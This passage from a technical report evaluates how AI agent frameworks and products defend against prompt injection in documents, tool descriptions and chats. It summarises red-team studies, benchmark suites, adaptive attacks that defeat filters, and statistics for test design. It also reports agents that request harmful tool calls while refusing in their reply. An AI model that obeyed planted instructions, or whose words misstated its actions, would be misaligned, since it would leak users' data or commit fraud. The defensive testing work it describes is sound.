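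The labels are experimental and off by default. When a developer turns them on but forgets to label a tool, the framework treats that tool's results as trusted and public. If the developer forgot the PDF reader, the supplier's text would count as trusted and the email tool would accept the call. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would close the gap but also block more legitimate calls, because one untrusted document already affects the rest of the run unless the developer removes it.

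### The frameworks compared

The table gives the default for a tool that a developer has registered but has not configured further. "Not checked" means the same as in the table of products.

| Framework | Tool runs without approval | Approval feature | Where generated code runs | Scan of tool results | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Yes | Middleware pauses the tools that the developer lists | Not checked | Not checked | LangChain; Mellafe Zuvic |
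| CrewAI | Yes | Hooks can block a call or ask a person | Outside services, since CrewAI removed its own tool | Developer can write a hook | CrewAI; Dantuluri and Sundi |
| AutoGen | Yes | A person joins the conversation | Docker support built in | Not checked | Rao; Del Rosario and colleagues |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Set for each function | Not checked | Left to the developer; optional trust labels | Microsoft |
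| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, unless the developer marks the tool | Set for each tool | Not checked | Developer can attach a check | OpenAI |
| LlamaIndex | Yes | A pause that the tool's author writes | Not checked | Not checked | Mellafe Zuvic |
| Claude Agent SDK, Google ADK, smolagents | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |

The defaults in the first column are too similar to give much reason to prefer one framework. The approval features differ more. LangChain, Microsoft's Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK can hold a particular call until a person approves or rejects it. A CrewAI developer can get the same result with a hook, though writing one that fails safely takes more care. AutoGen's method is the least suitable against prompt injection if the model's output triggers the approval request.

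### Framework effects and model effects

The audits show what a framework would do with a request from a hijacked model. Tests with real models also measure how often a model makes such a request, but their results can easily conflate the model's behavior with the framework's.

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, compared AutoGen and CrewAI by building the same university information system in each, with seven agents that could look up student records, search the web and run code. They tried 13 attacks once with each of five models on both frameworks, for 130 cases in total. The agents rejected 34 of 65 attacks on AutoGen (52.3%) and 20 of 65 on CrewAI (30.8%).

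All five models rejected fewer attacks on CrewAI, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Attacks rejected on AutoGen, out of 13 | Attacks rejected on CrewAI, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 |

Grok 2 accounts for 6 of the 14 additional rejections on AutoGen. Without it, the rejection rates would be 50% on AutoGen and 35% on the other framework. Each case was run only once, so the differences of one or two attacks for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o could easily be chance.

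Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to how the agents worked together. In their AutoGen version, an agent that handed over a request also passed on the whole conversation. In their CrewAI version, a central agent assigned parts of the work to the others. Nguyen and Husain suggest that the central agent could leave out details that would have made an attack obvious. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only that part of the design. AutoGen also supports other arrangements, such as the fixed turns in Rao's example, so the result may not apply to other AutoGen applications.

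The study is also weak evidence about prompt injection through documents. In most of the attacks, the user typed the request directly. Seven of the 13 only tried to make the agents reveal their instructions, their tools or the other agents in the system, and another requested student data, which Nguyen and Husain describe as a legitimate request. Only one attack hid instructions in outside content. It succeeded with one of the five models on AutoGen and two on CrewAI, which is too few to compare the frameworks. The models are also old now.

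Nguyen and Husain cite earlier work in which Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave both frameworks the same instructions, model and tools. The team found that most of the risks came from careless agent design, flaws in the tools and code execution without enough isolation, and did not depend on the framework.

Testing models in the same setup makes the effect of the model easier to see. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task. On average, 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time, and 12 cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, while GPT-4o mini always did. Both groups included models with high rates, so price is not a reliable guide. The test blocked any real effect, and one person wrote all the attacks.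 Still, a developer who switches to a cheaper model could greatly increase the number of harmful calls that the rest of the application has to stop.

### A test of DeepSeek Harness

The largest test of a single framework is more recent. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,560 runs of an open-source framework from the Chinese company DeepSeek, all with planted instructions. The researchers worked at the technology company Tencent and used its testing software. They combined 35 attacker goals with 16 kinds of content, such as web pages, calendar events and skills, and presented each combination both as plain text and as a file. They tested each version with the unaltered instruction and with 12 ways of disguising or strengthening it.

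The study used the framework's own agent loop throughout, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model. The tools for sending email, running commands and transferring money were simulated and only recorded calls, so the study counted attempted tool calls, not executed ones. It checked whether the attacks had succeeded using both fixed rules and a separate AI model.

Three conditions had the highest success rates:

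| Condition | Attack success rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text made the original task look finished; plain text | 17.0% | AI model |
| Instructions in hidden Unicode characters; file | 25.5% | Fixed rules |
| Instructions in a skill; file | 16.0% | Fixed rules |

Across all runs, the attacks succeeded only 5.6% of the time by the fixed rules and 5.3% by the AI judge. Both figures overstate how often the agent tried to take a harmful action, because three of the 35 goals needed only a particular piece of text in its answer. By the AI judge's count, attacks with these text-only goals succeeded 35.7% of the time and accounted for more than half of all successes, despite making up less than a tenth of the runs. Attacks with the other 32 goals, which needed a tool call, succeeded 2.5% of the time.

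That explanation cannot account for the hidden-character result. The attack succeeded in 116 of 455 runs, and only 39 of those runs had a text-only goal, so at least 77 of the successes must have been tool calls of the kind the attacker wanted. The same category had no successes when the testers presented the content as plain text. A developer who tested the invoice assistant only by pasting in text could miss the problem.

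The study shows little about how DeepSeek Harness compares with other frameworks because it tested only one framework and one model. The explicit refusals of the planted instruction, in 68.4% of runs, came from the model. The testers also supplied the tools that read the content, so the hidden-character result may partly reflect how those tools extracted text. The framework has hooks that can deny a call before it runs, and a later hook cannot reverse a denial by the built-in guard. Ying and colleagues did not find fault with these hooks, but the application's developer has to supply the rules. The 2.5% is therefore better read as how often this model issued a call for a harmful action than as how often DeepSeek Harness would fail in an application that used its hooks well.

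### Who should set the limits

Microsoft calls the security of an agent a shared responsibility. Agent Framework supplies the building blocks, and the developer validates inputs, secures the flow of data and configures the tools. The framework sets no limits on message length or request rate because, Microsoft says, "it doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario". Microsoft makes this argument only about those limits, but it applies at least as well to tool calls. A general library's maintainers can't know how large a refund a shop allows, or whether an address belongs to the firm's accountant. Many agents also run with nobody present, and a library that paused every call for approval would make them useless until the developer changed the setting.

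However, a framework can require approval for a tool until the developer chooses a rule for it. *Per-tool approval mode*, a proposal for AI agents in the website software Drupal, would let developers allow a tool to run freely, require approval once per session or require it every time. A tool that nobody had configured would require approval every time. The developer of the invoice assistant could still let it email the accountant without approval, but would have to choose that setting deliberately.

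In June, Microsoft contributor westey-m (2026) proposed a similar change in *Python*, which would make Agent Framework's built-in tools for a shared file store require approval by default, with an easy way to let read-only calls through. Most of those tools had previously run without approval, so an agent could change the store without the application being able to prevent it. The proposal is labelled "breaking", meaning that existing applications may need changes. That is a good reason to introduce such a default early, before many applications depend on the old one.

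A stricter default can also fail the way approval prompts did in Claude Code. A developer who has to approve dozens of harmless calls during testing may turn approval off for every tool and never turn it back on. The application would then be no safer than if approval had never been required, but the setting would appear in its code, where a colleague or an auditor could find it and ask why the email tool needs no approval. If the framework allows every call by default, the code may contain nothing that draws attention to the risk.

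The argument that a library's developers can't know the application is much weaker when a safeguard fails. CrewAI could have refused to run an agent's code when Docker was missing without knowing what the agent was for, and it told CERT/CC that it was considering that change before it removed the tool. Similarly, CrewAI could let developers mark a hook as a safety check and block the call whenever that hook crashed, while still ignoring errors in hooks that only keep statistics.

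## Designing a test of default protection

To measure how often hidden text in an invoice would get the customer list sent out, someone has to run the product on tampered documents, in a place where no real data can leak, and record what it does. The bookkeeper's firm can't get this rate from a product's documentation or a framework's code.

### The test, step by step

These steps contain no attack text. Testers can take it from the published suites, which also makes the test easier for others to repeat.

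1. Fix the version and the settings. Record the default on a fresh profile, turn off automatic updates, and keep the model, plan, permission mode and tools the same until the last run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), who reviewed how well-known agent benchmark papers describe their tests, complain that two papers can report different numbers for the same benchmark and model name and leave no way to tell why.

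2. Define the forbidden action before the first run. The definition should name a tool and the values that make a call harmful, such as an email to an address outside the firm that contains part of the customer list. Count each forbidden action separately. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports an average success rate of 57% for five attacker goals. These ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing the user's largest files. The theft succeeded less often than the average suggests, but it would do far more damage.

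3. Build an isolated environment. Use a disposable virtual machine with invented data and no real accounts, and replace the email tool with one that records each message and sends nothing. The replacement needs the same name, description and labels as the original, because a product may use these to decide when to ask for approval. For shell commands, set up a fake outside server that only the virtual machine can reach. If commands have nothing to connect to, every upload fails, and the product gets credit for the tester's own isolation.

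4. Run each task in a clean and a tampered version. The request and the files should be the same, apart from the planted text. The clean run shows whether the agent can do the task at all, and whether the forbidden action ever happens without an attack. Supply the tampered document as a real file, since hidden characters worked against DeepSeek Harness only in files.

5. Log attempted and executed calls separately. One log records what the model requests. A second, placed behind the product's checks, records what reaches the tool. If a call reaches the recording tool with the attacker's values, count it as executed, because the real tool would have acted on it.

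6. Measure whether useful work still gets done. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tried an injection detector that stopped every attack in one set of conversational tasks. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking from 52% to 7%.

Each tampered run then has one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | What the logs show | What it means |
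|---|---|---|
| Not reached | The agent never opened the tampered content | No evidence about protection |
| No attempt | The agent read the content but did not request the forbidden call | The model resisted, perhaps with a scanner's help |
| Blocked | The model requested the call, and a classifier, rule or sandbox stopped it | A check worked |
| Waiting for a person | The call triggered an approval prompt | Protection depends on who answers |
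| Executed | The call reached the tool with the attacker's values | The default failed |

Approval prompts need their own row because a test script can refuse every one, while the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If prompts counted as blocks, a product that always asked for approval would get a perfect score, even though its users might be less protected in practice.

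The wording of the user's request also matters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left open. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and let the content determine what the agent should do. A precise request such as "summarise this invoice" is therefore quite a different test from an open-ended one such as "deal with this supplier's email". A tester who uses only precise requests will probably make the product look safer than it is in an office where people make open-ended ones.

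### What the published suites measure

The best-known suites differ in how much of an agent's work they reproduce. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests a single decision. Each of its 1,054 cases starts after the agent has fetched content, such as a product review, that contains a planted instruction. The score depends on what the agent does next. A theft counts only if the agent retrieves the private data and then sends it.

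*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks they must carry out from start to finish. It has 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, and 629 test cases that each combine one of these tasks with an attacker's goal. Ordinary code then checks the final state, for example whether money has moved. The suite reports three rates: tasks completed without an attack, tasks completed under attack with no harmful side effects, and attacker goals achieved.

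*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of attack, including false entries in an agent's memory. It has ten scenarios and over 400 tools, and counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tools.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest and largest of the four. The platform imitates more than 50 real services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and copies the names, descriptions and input formats of their tools. It has 2,806 ordinary tasks and 3,876 attacks. In 1,998 of the attacks, an honest user asks for something else and the attack reaches the agent indirectly, which can be through an email, a web page, a tool's description or a skill. As in AgentDojo, code checks what has changed in the simulated service.

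The 2024 scores are now only of historical interest because the models are long out of date. GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of InjecAgent's basic cases, attacks succeeded against AgentDojo's best agents less than 25% of the time, and the highest average attack success rate in Agent Security Bench was 84.3%. The suites count different things, so these rates can't be compared directly.

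A tester can run AgentDojo without building anything. CAISI fixed bugs in it, added goals such as running a malicious program, and published the result. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, includes a packaged version of AgentDojo. This version tests a chosen model in AgentDojo's own loop, so it can't show what Claude Code's classifier or Codex's sandbox would have stopped. DTap can test whole products, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, by connecting its simulated services through MCP. That is much closer to testing a product's default protections, though it would barely exercise a sandbox that covers only shell commands.

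### Why a simple filter can look sufficient

Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a second model between the tools and the agent and instructed it to rewrite each tool result without anything that looked like an injection. With GPT-4o as the agent, this filter reduced attack success from 58% to zero on AgentDojo and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent.

The researchers instead concluded that the attacks were too weak. They attacked the filter again on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using harder attacks whenever easier ones failed, and its failure rate rose from zero to 30%. The failure rate of PromptArmor, another model-based filter, rose from 8% to 75.5%. The two filters had performed almost equally well against the original attacks.

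Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the test suites. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%, so most of the apparent vulnerability had come from the test. An agent could also earn full marks for useful work by calling every ordinary tool it had, in any order.

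AgentDojo originally understated how much useful work agents could do under attack. Some planted instructions replaced text that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so it could not finish the task even if it ignored the attack. Some checks also failed agents that completed the task but sent an extra message. After corrections, the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%. InjecAgent doesn't measure useful work, so a defence that stopped the agent from doing anything would get a perfect score.

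Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend their own corrected version of AgentDojo and advise against using InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench numbers. They have an interest in their version, but the suites' faults are plain from how they work. InjecAgent may still be useful as a quick check of whether a model follows obvious planted commands, but a good score is very weak evidence that a product is safe.

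### Fixed, held-out and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same text every time. It shows whether a product resists attacks that are already known, and whether an update has made one of them work again. It is easy to repeat and to compare between versions. But the product's developers may have trained or tuned it on the same examples.

Held-out tests use tasks or attacks that were not used during development, so they show whether a result carries over to new cases. Apollo Research's unseen attacks on Anthropic's classifier were one such test. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for running several benchmarks together, reports that defences effective on one benchmark often fail on others.

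In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the attack to the defence, as a determined criminal would. CAISI ran such a test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. With the UK AI Security Institute, it developed attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and then tried them on held-out ones. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the task in advance.

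Other studies find the same gap with defences installed. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, on an agent running GPT-4o mini. It blocked all the fixed attacks but let 28% of the adaptive ones succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks against each of several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to defeat with new ones.

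Five of the defences that Ma and colleagues tried on GPT-4o mini kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, and one of them, Progent, also withstood the adaptive attacks. Progent restricts which tool calls the agent may make, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack. This is consistent with the case for authorization outside the model, although Ma and colleagues also found that many defences either remained insecure or blocked a lot of useful work.

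DTap's attacks are harder to classify. DTap adjusts them until they work against a stand-in agent, such as one built with the OpenAI Agents SDK and GPT-5.1, then runs them unchanged on every other agent. This makes the comparison repeatable, and the attacks are stronger than hand-written ones. But an agent may do worse just because it resembles the stand-in, and a low attack success rate against a very different agent doesn't show that it would resist attacks adjusted to it.

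People also find attacks that automated methods miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester who can draw attacks from only one source should therefore prefer those that have worked on a more resistant model.

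The bookkeeper's firm can run fixed attacks after each update and try a few tasks of its own that aren't in any test suite. It probably can't do good adaptive testing, which takes skill and time, so it would do better to look for published adaptive tests of the product. If there are none, the firm won't know whether a determined attacker could succeed, even if every fixed attack fails.

### Where the planted text appears

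A test can also make an agent look safe only because the agent never read the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives an example. Rashidi gave 20 tasks to a ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls, running on GPT-4o mini, and planted an instruction in the result of one of its first five tool calls. The attack's success rate fell from 60% at the first call to zero at the fourth and fifth, a drop that could be mistaken for the agent becoming more careful as it worked.

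Rashidi also recorded whether the agent had made enough calls to meet the instruction. Separating those runs changes the picture:

| Position of planted text | Attacks that succeeded, out of 20 | Runs that reached the text | Success among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0% |

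Most of the fall came from agents finishing early. Every task needed at most three tools, so an agent reached the fourth or fifth position only if it made calls it didn't need. Among the runs that reached the text, the rate at the second position was close to the rate at the first. The rate may really have been lower at the third, but seven runs are too few to tell.

Cleaning only the first tool result would be a poor default. Rashidi suggests it as a low-overhead defence, noting that it would have caught 67% of the successful attacks, but that figure depends on the study's short tasks. An agent that works through a long mailbox may meet hostile text at its fortieth call. A test should place hostile text at several points, use tasks that can't be finished without reading it, and exclude from the success rate any run in which the agent never reached it. Testers should still report how many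 runs they excluded.

The same study recorded no successes against Claude Haiku 4.5 at any position. But when the injected text was in the first tool result, Haiku answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling any tool, so it never read the text. Only the other 11 runs are evidence of resistance. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when users asked directly for harmful actions. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls of the five models tested, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

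### How much a number of runs can show

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A dishonest supplier can make 20 attempts by sending 20 invoices. If p is 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95)^20, or about 64%.

The formula works only if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. CAISI tried its five attacker goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula would have predicted almost 100% if every case had a 57% chance on each attempt, so the cases probably differed a great deal. Repetition adds little when an attack nearly always works, and 25 attempts may all fail when it almost never does. Testers should therefore apply the formula to one scenario at a time, not to an average.

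A test with no successes only puts an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n. This is the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. After 20 trials without a success, the bound is about 15%. Rashidi, using a slightly different method, gives 16.1% for the positions with no successes in 20 runs. A tester needs about 300 independent trials without a success to lower the bound to 1%. Sixty would lower it to 5%, but a 5% rate still gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

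The trials also have to be independent evidence about what the tester wants to know. Suppose the firm tests ten tampered invoices 30 times each and sees no forbidden call. The 300 runs are good evidence that these ten invoices rarely work, but weaker evidence about other tampered invoices. If a quarter of all tampered invoices usually worked, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. For new invoices, n is therefore closer to 10 than to 300.

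For AI benchmarks in general, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the questions are themselves a sample. Repeating a question shows how consistent a model is on it, but not how much questions differ.

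The published suites have the same limitation, although it is less obvious because they are large. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, so a model that handles one request safely may pass 62 related cases. Dividing three by 1,054 would make the result look much more certain than it is. Gupta and colleagues accounted for this by grouping the 384 harmful requests for each model into 128 clusters of related prompts and resampling whole clusters to calculate their margins of error.

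With a limited budget, testing new scenarios is usually more useful than repeating old ones. Repeating a scenario becomes useful once it has shown any sign of failure, because the repeats show how often an attacker who kept trying would succeed.

### Mistakes in scoring

A tester can easily mistake a refusal in the model's reply for a blocked action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models harmful requests and simulated tools. All six sometimes requested the forbidden tool call and then refused in their final reply. This happened 219 times even when the standing instructions told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. In the same study, software that blocked the forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted the calls just as often, so a test that counted only attempts would have missed the benefit.

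A model's refusals in chat don't predict much about its tool use either. Gupta and colleagues gave models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) likewise concludes that a written refusal doesn't prove that the model withheld the call. In these studies the user asked for the harm, so the rates don't carry over to hidden text in a document. Scoring by written refusals is unreliable for injection tests too, because Chen and colleagues saw agents under attack carry out harmful actions and refuse afterwards. They suspect this happens because some frameworks let a model request several calls at once.

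Testing a model without its product leaves out the protections the firm wants to know about, and can also give the wrong failure rate for the model itself. In DTap's indirect attacks, GPT-5.2 failed 46.7% of the time in the OpenAI Agents SDK and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw. NAAIMES (2026), a guide to good practice in AI evaluation, notes that agent tests raise extra questions about the software around the model and the configuration of the sandbox. It refers readers to other documents on these, including a draft introduced in CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

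Automated judges also make mistakes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to score AgentDojo because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. A judge can apply a different standard than fixed rules do. In the DeepSeek Harness test, the AI judge found partial compliance in 7.3% of runs, while the fixed rules found it in 2.0%. Gupta and colleagues checked their AI judge of refusals against a second model, and the two agreed on 97.4% of 538 examples. However, both models came from Anthropic and could make the same mistakes.

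The best check is for a person to read a sample of full transcripts, including runs that the judge passed. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts to catch agents that cheat in evaluations, and doing so will also catch tool calls that the judge misread. Fixed rules need the same check, because those that Gupta and colleagues used to detect unsafe calls also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. With errors of that size, a tester who didn't read the flagged runs could not distinguish a product that fails 1% of the time from one that never fails.

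## What tests of products and models have found

In July 2026, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested Claude Code in auto mode with three Claude models. It made 720 attacks against each model, and all of them failed. Anthropic had commissioned the test and used the result to support making auto mode the default. Other tests from the past year found attack success rates of 10% to 30% against a whole product, and up to 100% for particular attacks on particular models. Much of the difference comes from what each test attacked and how.

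### Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code and Codex

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encountered planted instructions while working on another task, and ran each scenario ten times. It tested Claude Code v2.1.205 and Codex v0.144.5, the newest public versions on 17 July. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data, financial fraud or phished credentials. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios.

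| Product and mode | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The second row shows that auto mode contributed very little to the zero. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% of 2,160 runs leaves about two successful attacks for the injection scanner and the classifier to stop. The test is therefore strong evidence that these models resist this kind of attack, but it provides almost no evidence about what auto mode would do once a model had been fooled. The classifier's miss rates in Anthropic's and Apollo Research's tests are a better guide to that.

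With full access, 137 of the 720 attacks on Codex succeeded. With Auto-review, 42 did, about two thirds fewer. Auto-review may not have checked all 42, because the agents used a browser through MCP tools and Auto-review considers only those MCP calls that require approval. Anthropic does not report how many of the successful attacks reached the reviewer.

The table doesn't rank the two products as they ship. Neither Codex row uses the default setting, in which the user decides on requests to leave the sandbox. The sandbox, Codex's main protection, doesn't cover MCP tools, so a test built around an MCP browser largely bypasses it. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same simple browser connection, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic advises treating the results as measuring the underlying model. It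 also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change the Codex figure.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the results. The attacks might therefore work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, which would make the zero more impressive. But Anthropic trained the newer models after Opus 4.7 and may have fixed the weaknesses that the attacks relied on. Nobody adapted the attacks to the models and checks in the table, and adaptive attacks have often succeeded where fixed ones failed.

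Given an observed rate of zero, the 95% upper bound on the true rate depends on what counts as a separate trial. It would be about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent. But for a scenario the test did not include, such as the bookkeeper's invoice, the 72 scenarios are the better count, and the bound is about 4%. Pooling the three models doesn't lower that bound, because all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

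The same problem affects the 42 successes against Codex. They could have come from five scenarios that worked nearly every time, or from 42 that worked once each. The difference matters because a criminal could keep reusing a reliable attack, whereas one that works one time in ten gives the victim more chances to notice. Anthropic published only average rates, with separate figures for tools that return text and for tasks that use a browser through screenshots. OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks.

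### Seven applications with a malicious tool

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares seven MCP clients, including some that Trajectory Labs did not test. MCP clients are applications that let a model use tools from MCP servers. The seven are Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, the coding assistants Cline and Continue, which run inside the VS Code editor, and Langflow, a visual tool for building AI workflows. The tests date from November 2025, so all the versions are about a year old.

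The hostile text was in the tools' descriptions, not in a document. The researchers connected each client to their own malicious server, then made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The descriptions were written to make the agent do one of four things: pass private files to the tool, record what the user did with other tools, show a misleading link, or download and run a script. "Partial" means that the attack partly worked, but the client gave a warning or limited it.

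| Client and version | Private files | Recording of tool use | Misleading link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
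| Langflow 1.7 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Cursor did worst by a wide margin. In the private files test, the agent read two files and passed their contents to the tool in a field the user did not notice, while the screen seemed to show only a request to add two numbers. Approval prompts can't protect users who don't see what a call contains. Only Cline displayed all the values of a call prominently.

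Some of the other verdicts are less informative than they appear. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were rated "safe" from misleading links because the terminal did not produce clickable ones. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed", and the researchers also urged Claude Desktop to run it, so the verdicts on that attack partly reflect how clients respond when users ask for something dangerous. The study gives one verdict for each combination of attack and client, so it can't show how often an attack would work.

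The comparison's results also depend partly on which model each client used. In Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, it was the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that refused to hand over private files. Cursor used several models on its default setting. It might have done better on that test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though its approval screen would have been no clearer. Huang and colleagues found that when a user added a server, five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions for hostile text at all, and the other two checked them only in part. A user who switched to a weaker model could therefore lose much of the protection without changing anything else.

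To carry out this attack, the attacker has to get the user to connect a malicious server or take over one that the user already trusts. A supplier can't do it by sending an invoice. Once the malicious server is connected, its descriptions are in the prompt before the agent opens any document, and they may stay there for every task. For the bookkeeper, this study is mainly a reason to be careful about adding connectors.

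### OpenClaw with real accounts

Most tests simulate the agent's mailbox and bank. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) instead gave OpenClaw real accounts that the researchers controlled: Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The agent ran on a rented server with a live browser. The attacks tried to make it search for wallet details and email them out, turn off the firewall, run a script, forward a summary of private emails, or send cryptocurrency.

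The benchmark has 169 cases, each combining a place for the planted text, a way of presenting it and one of these goals. A case counted as successful only if the planted text affected the run and the attacker's goal was achieved. A language model judged this, and the researchers also checked any traces the action left, such as sent emails, transaction records and changed security settings. The success rates therefore mostly describe executed calls. The researchers tested five models, all from before mid-May 2026.

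| Where the planted text was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the server | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
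| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chats | 154 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

The last row, calculated from the others, affects how to read the totals. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 cases, 15 of them in group chats, where every model failed every time. Zhao and colleagues traced the likely cause to OpenClaw, which gave messages from any group member the same label as messages from the agent's owner, but labelled emails and web pages as tool results. The attack worked even from an account that had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately. A better model won't reliably fix this, since the software labels a stranger's message as the user's. OpenClaw's developers could change the label, and an owner can keep the agent out of groups.

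The bookkeeper's invoice is most like the cases in the email and file rows, where results varied widely between models. Planted text in a file succeeded in none of the 50 cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and in half of them with GLM-5, in the same product with the same tools. But GLM-5 did as well as Kimi K2.5 on email, so the ranking of models depends on where the text arrives, even within one product. The repository row has too few cases to give a useful rate, but four of the models failed all four cases and Claude Opus 4.6 failed two, so none of them is clearly safe to use on a stranger's code.

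Zhao and colleagues seem to have run each model once per case, and they acknowledge that repeated runs would show the uncertainty better. The judge, GPT-5.3, also belongs to the same family as one of the models it judged. Neither problem could explain a difference as large as the one between 0% and 50%.

They then added two protections and repeated the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex. A filter looked for known injection patterns in what the model was about to read, and a set of fixed rules allowed each tool call, blocked it or held it for a person to review. No attack succeeded. In 123 ordinary tasks with 899 tool calls, the rules held eight calls and blocked one.

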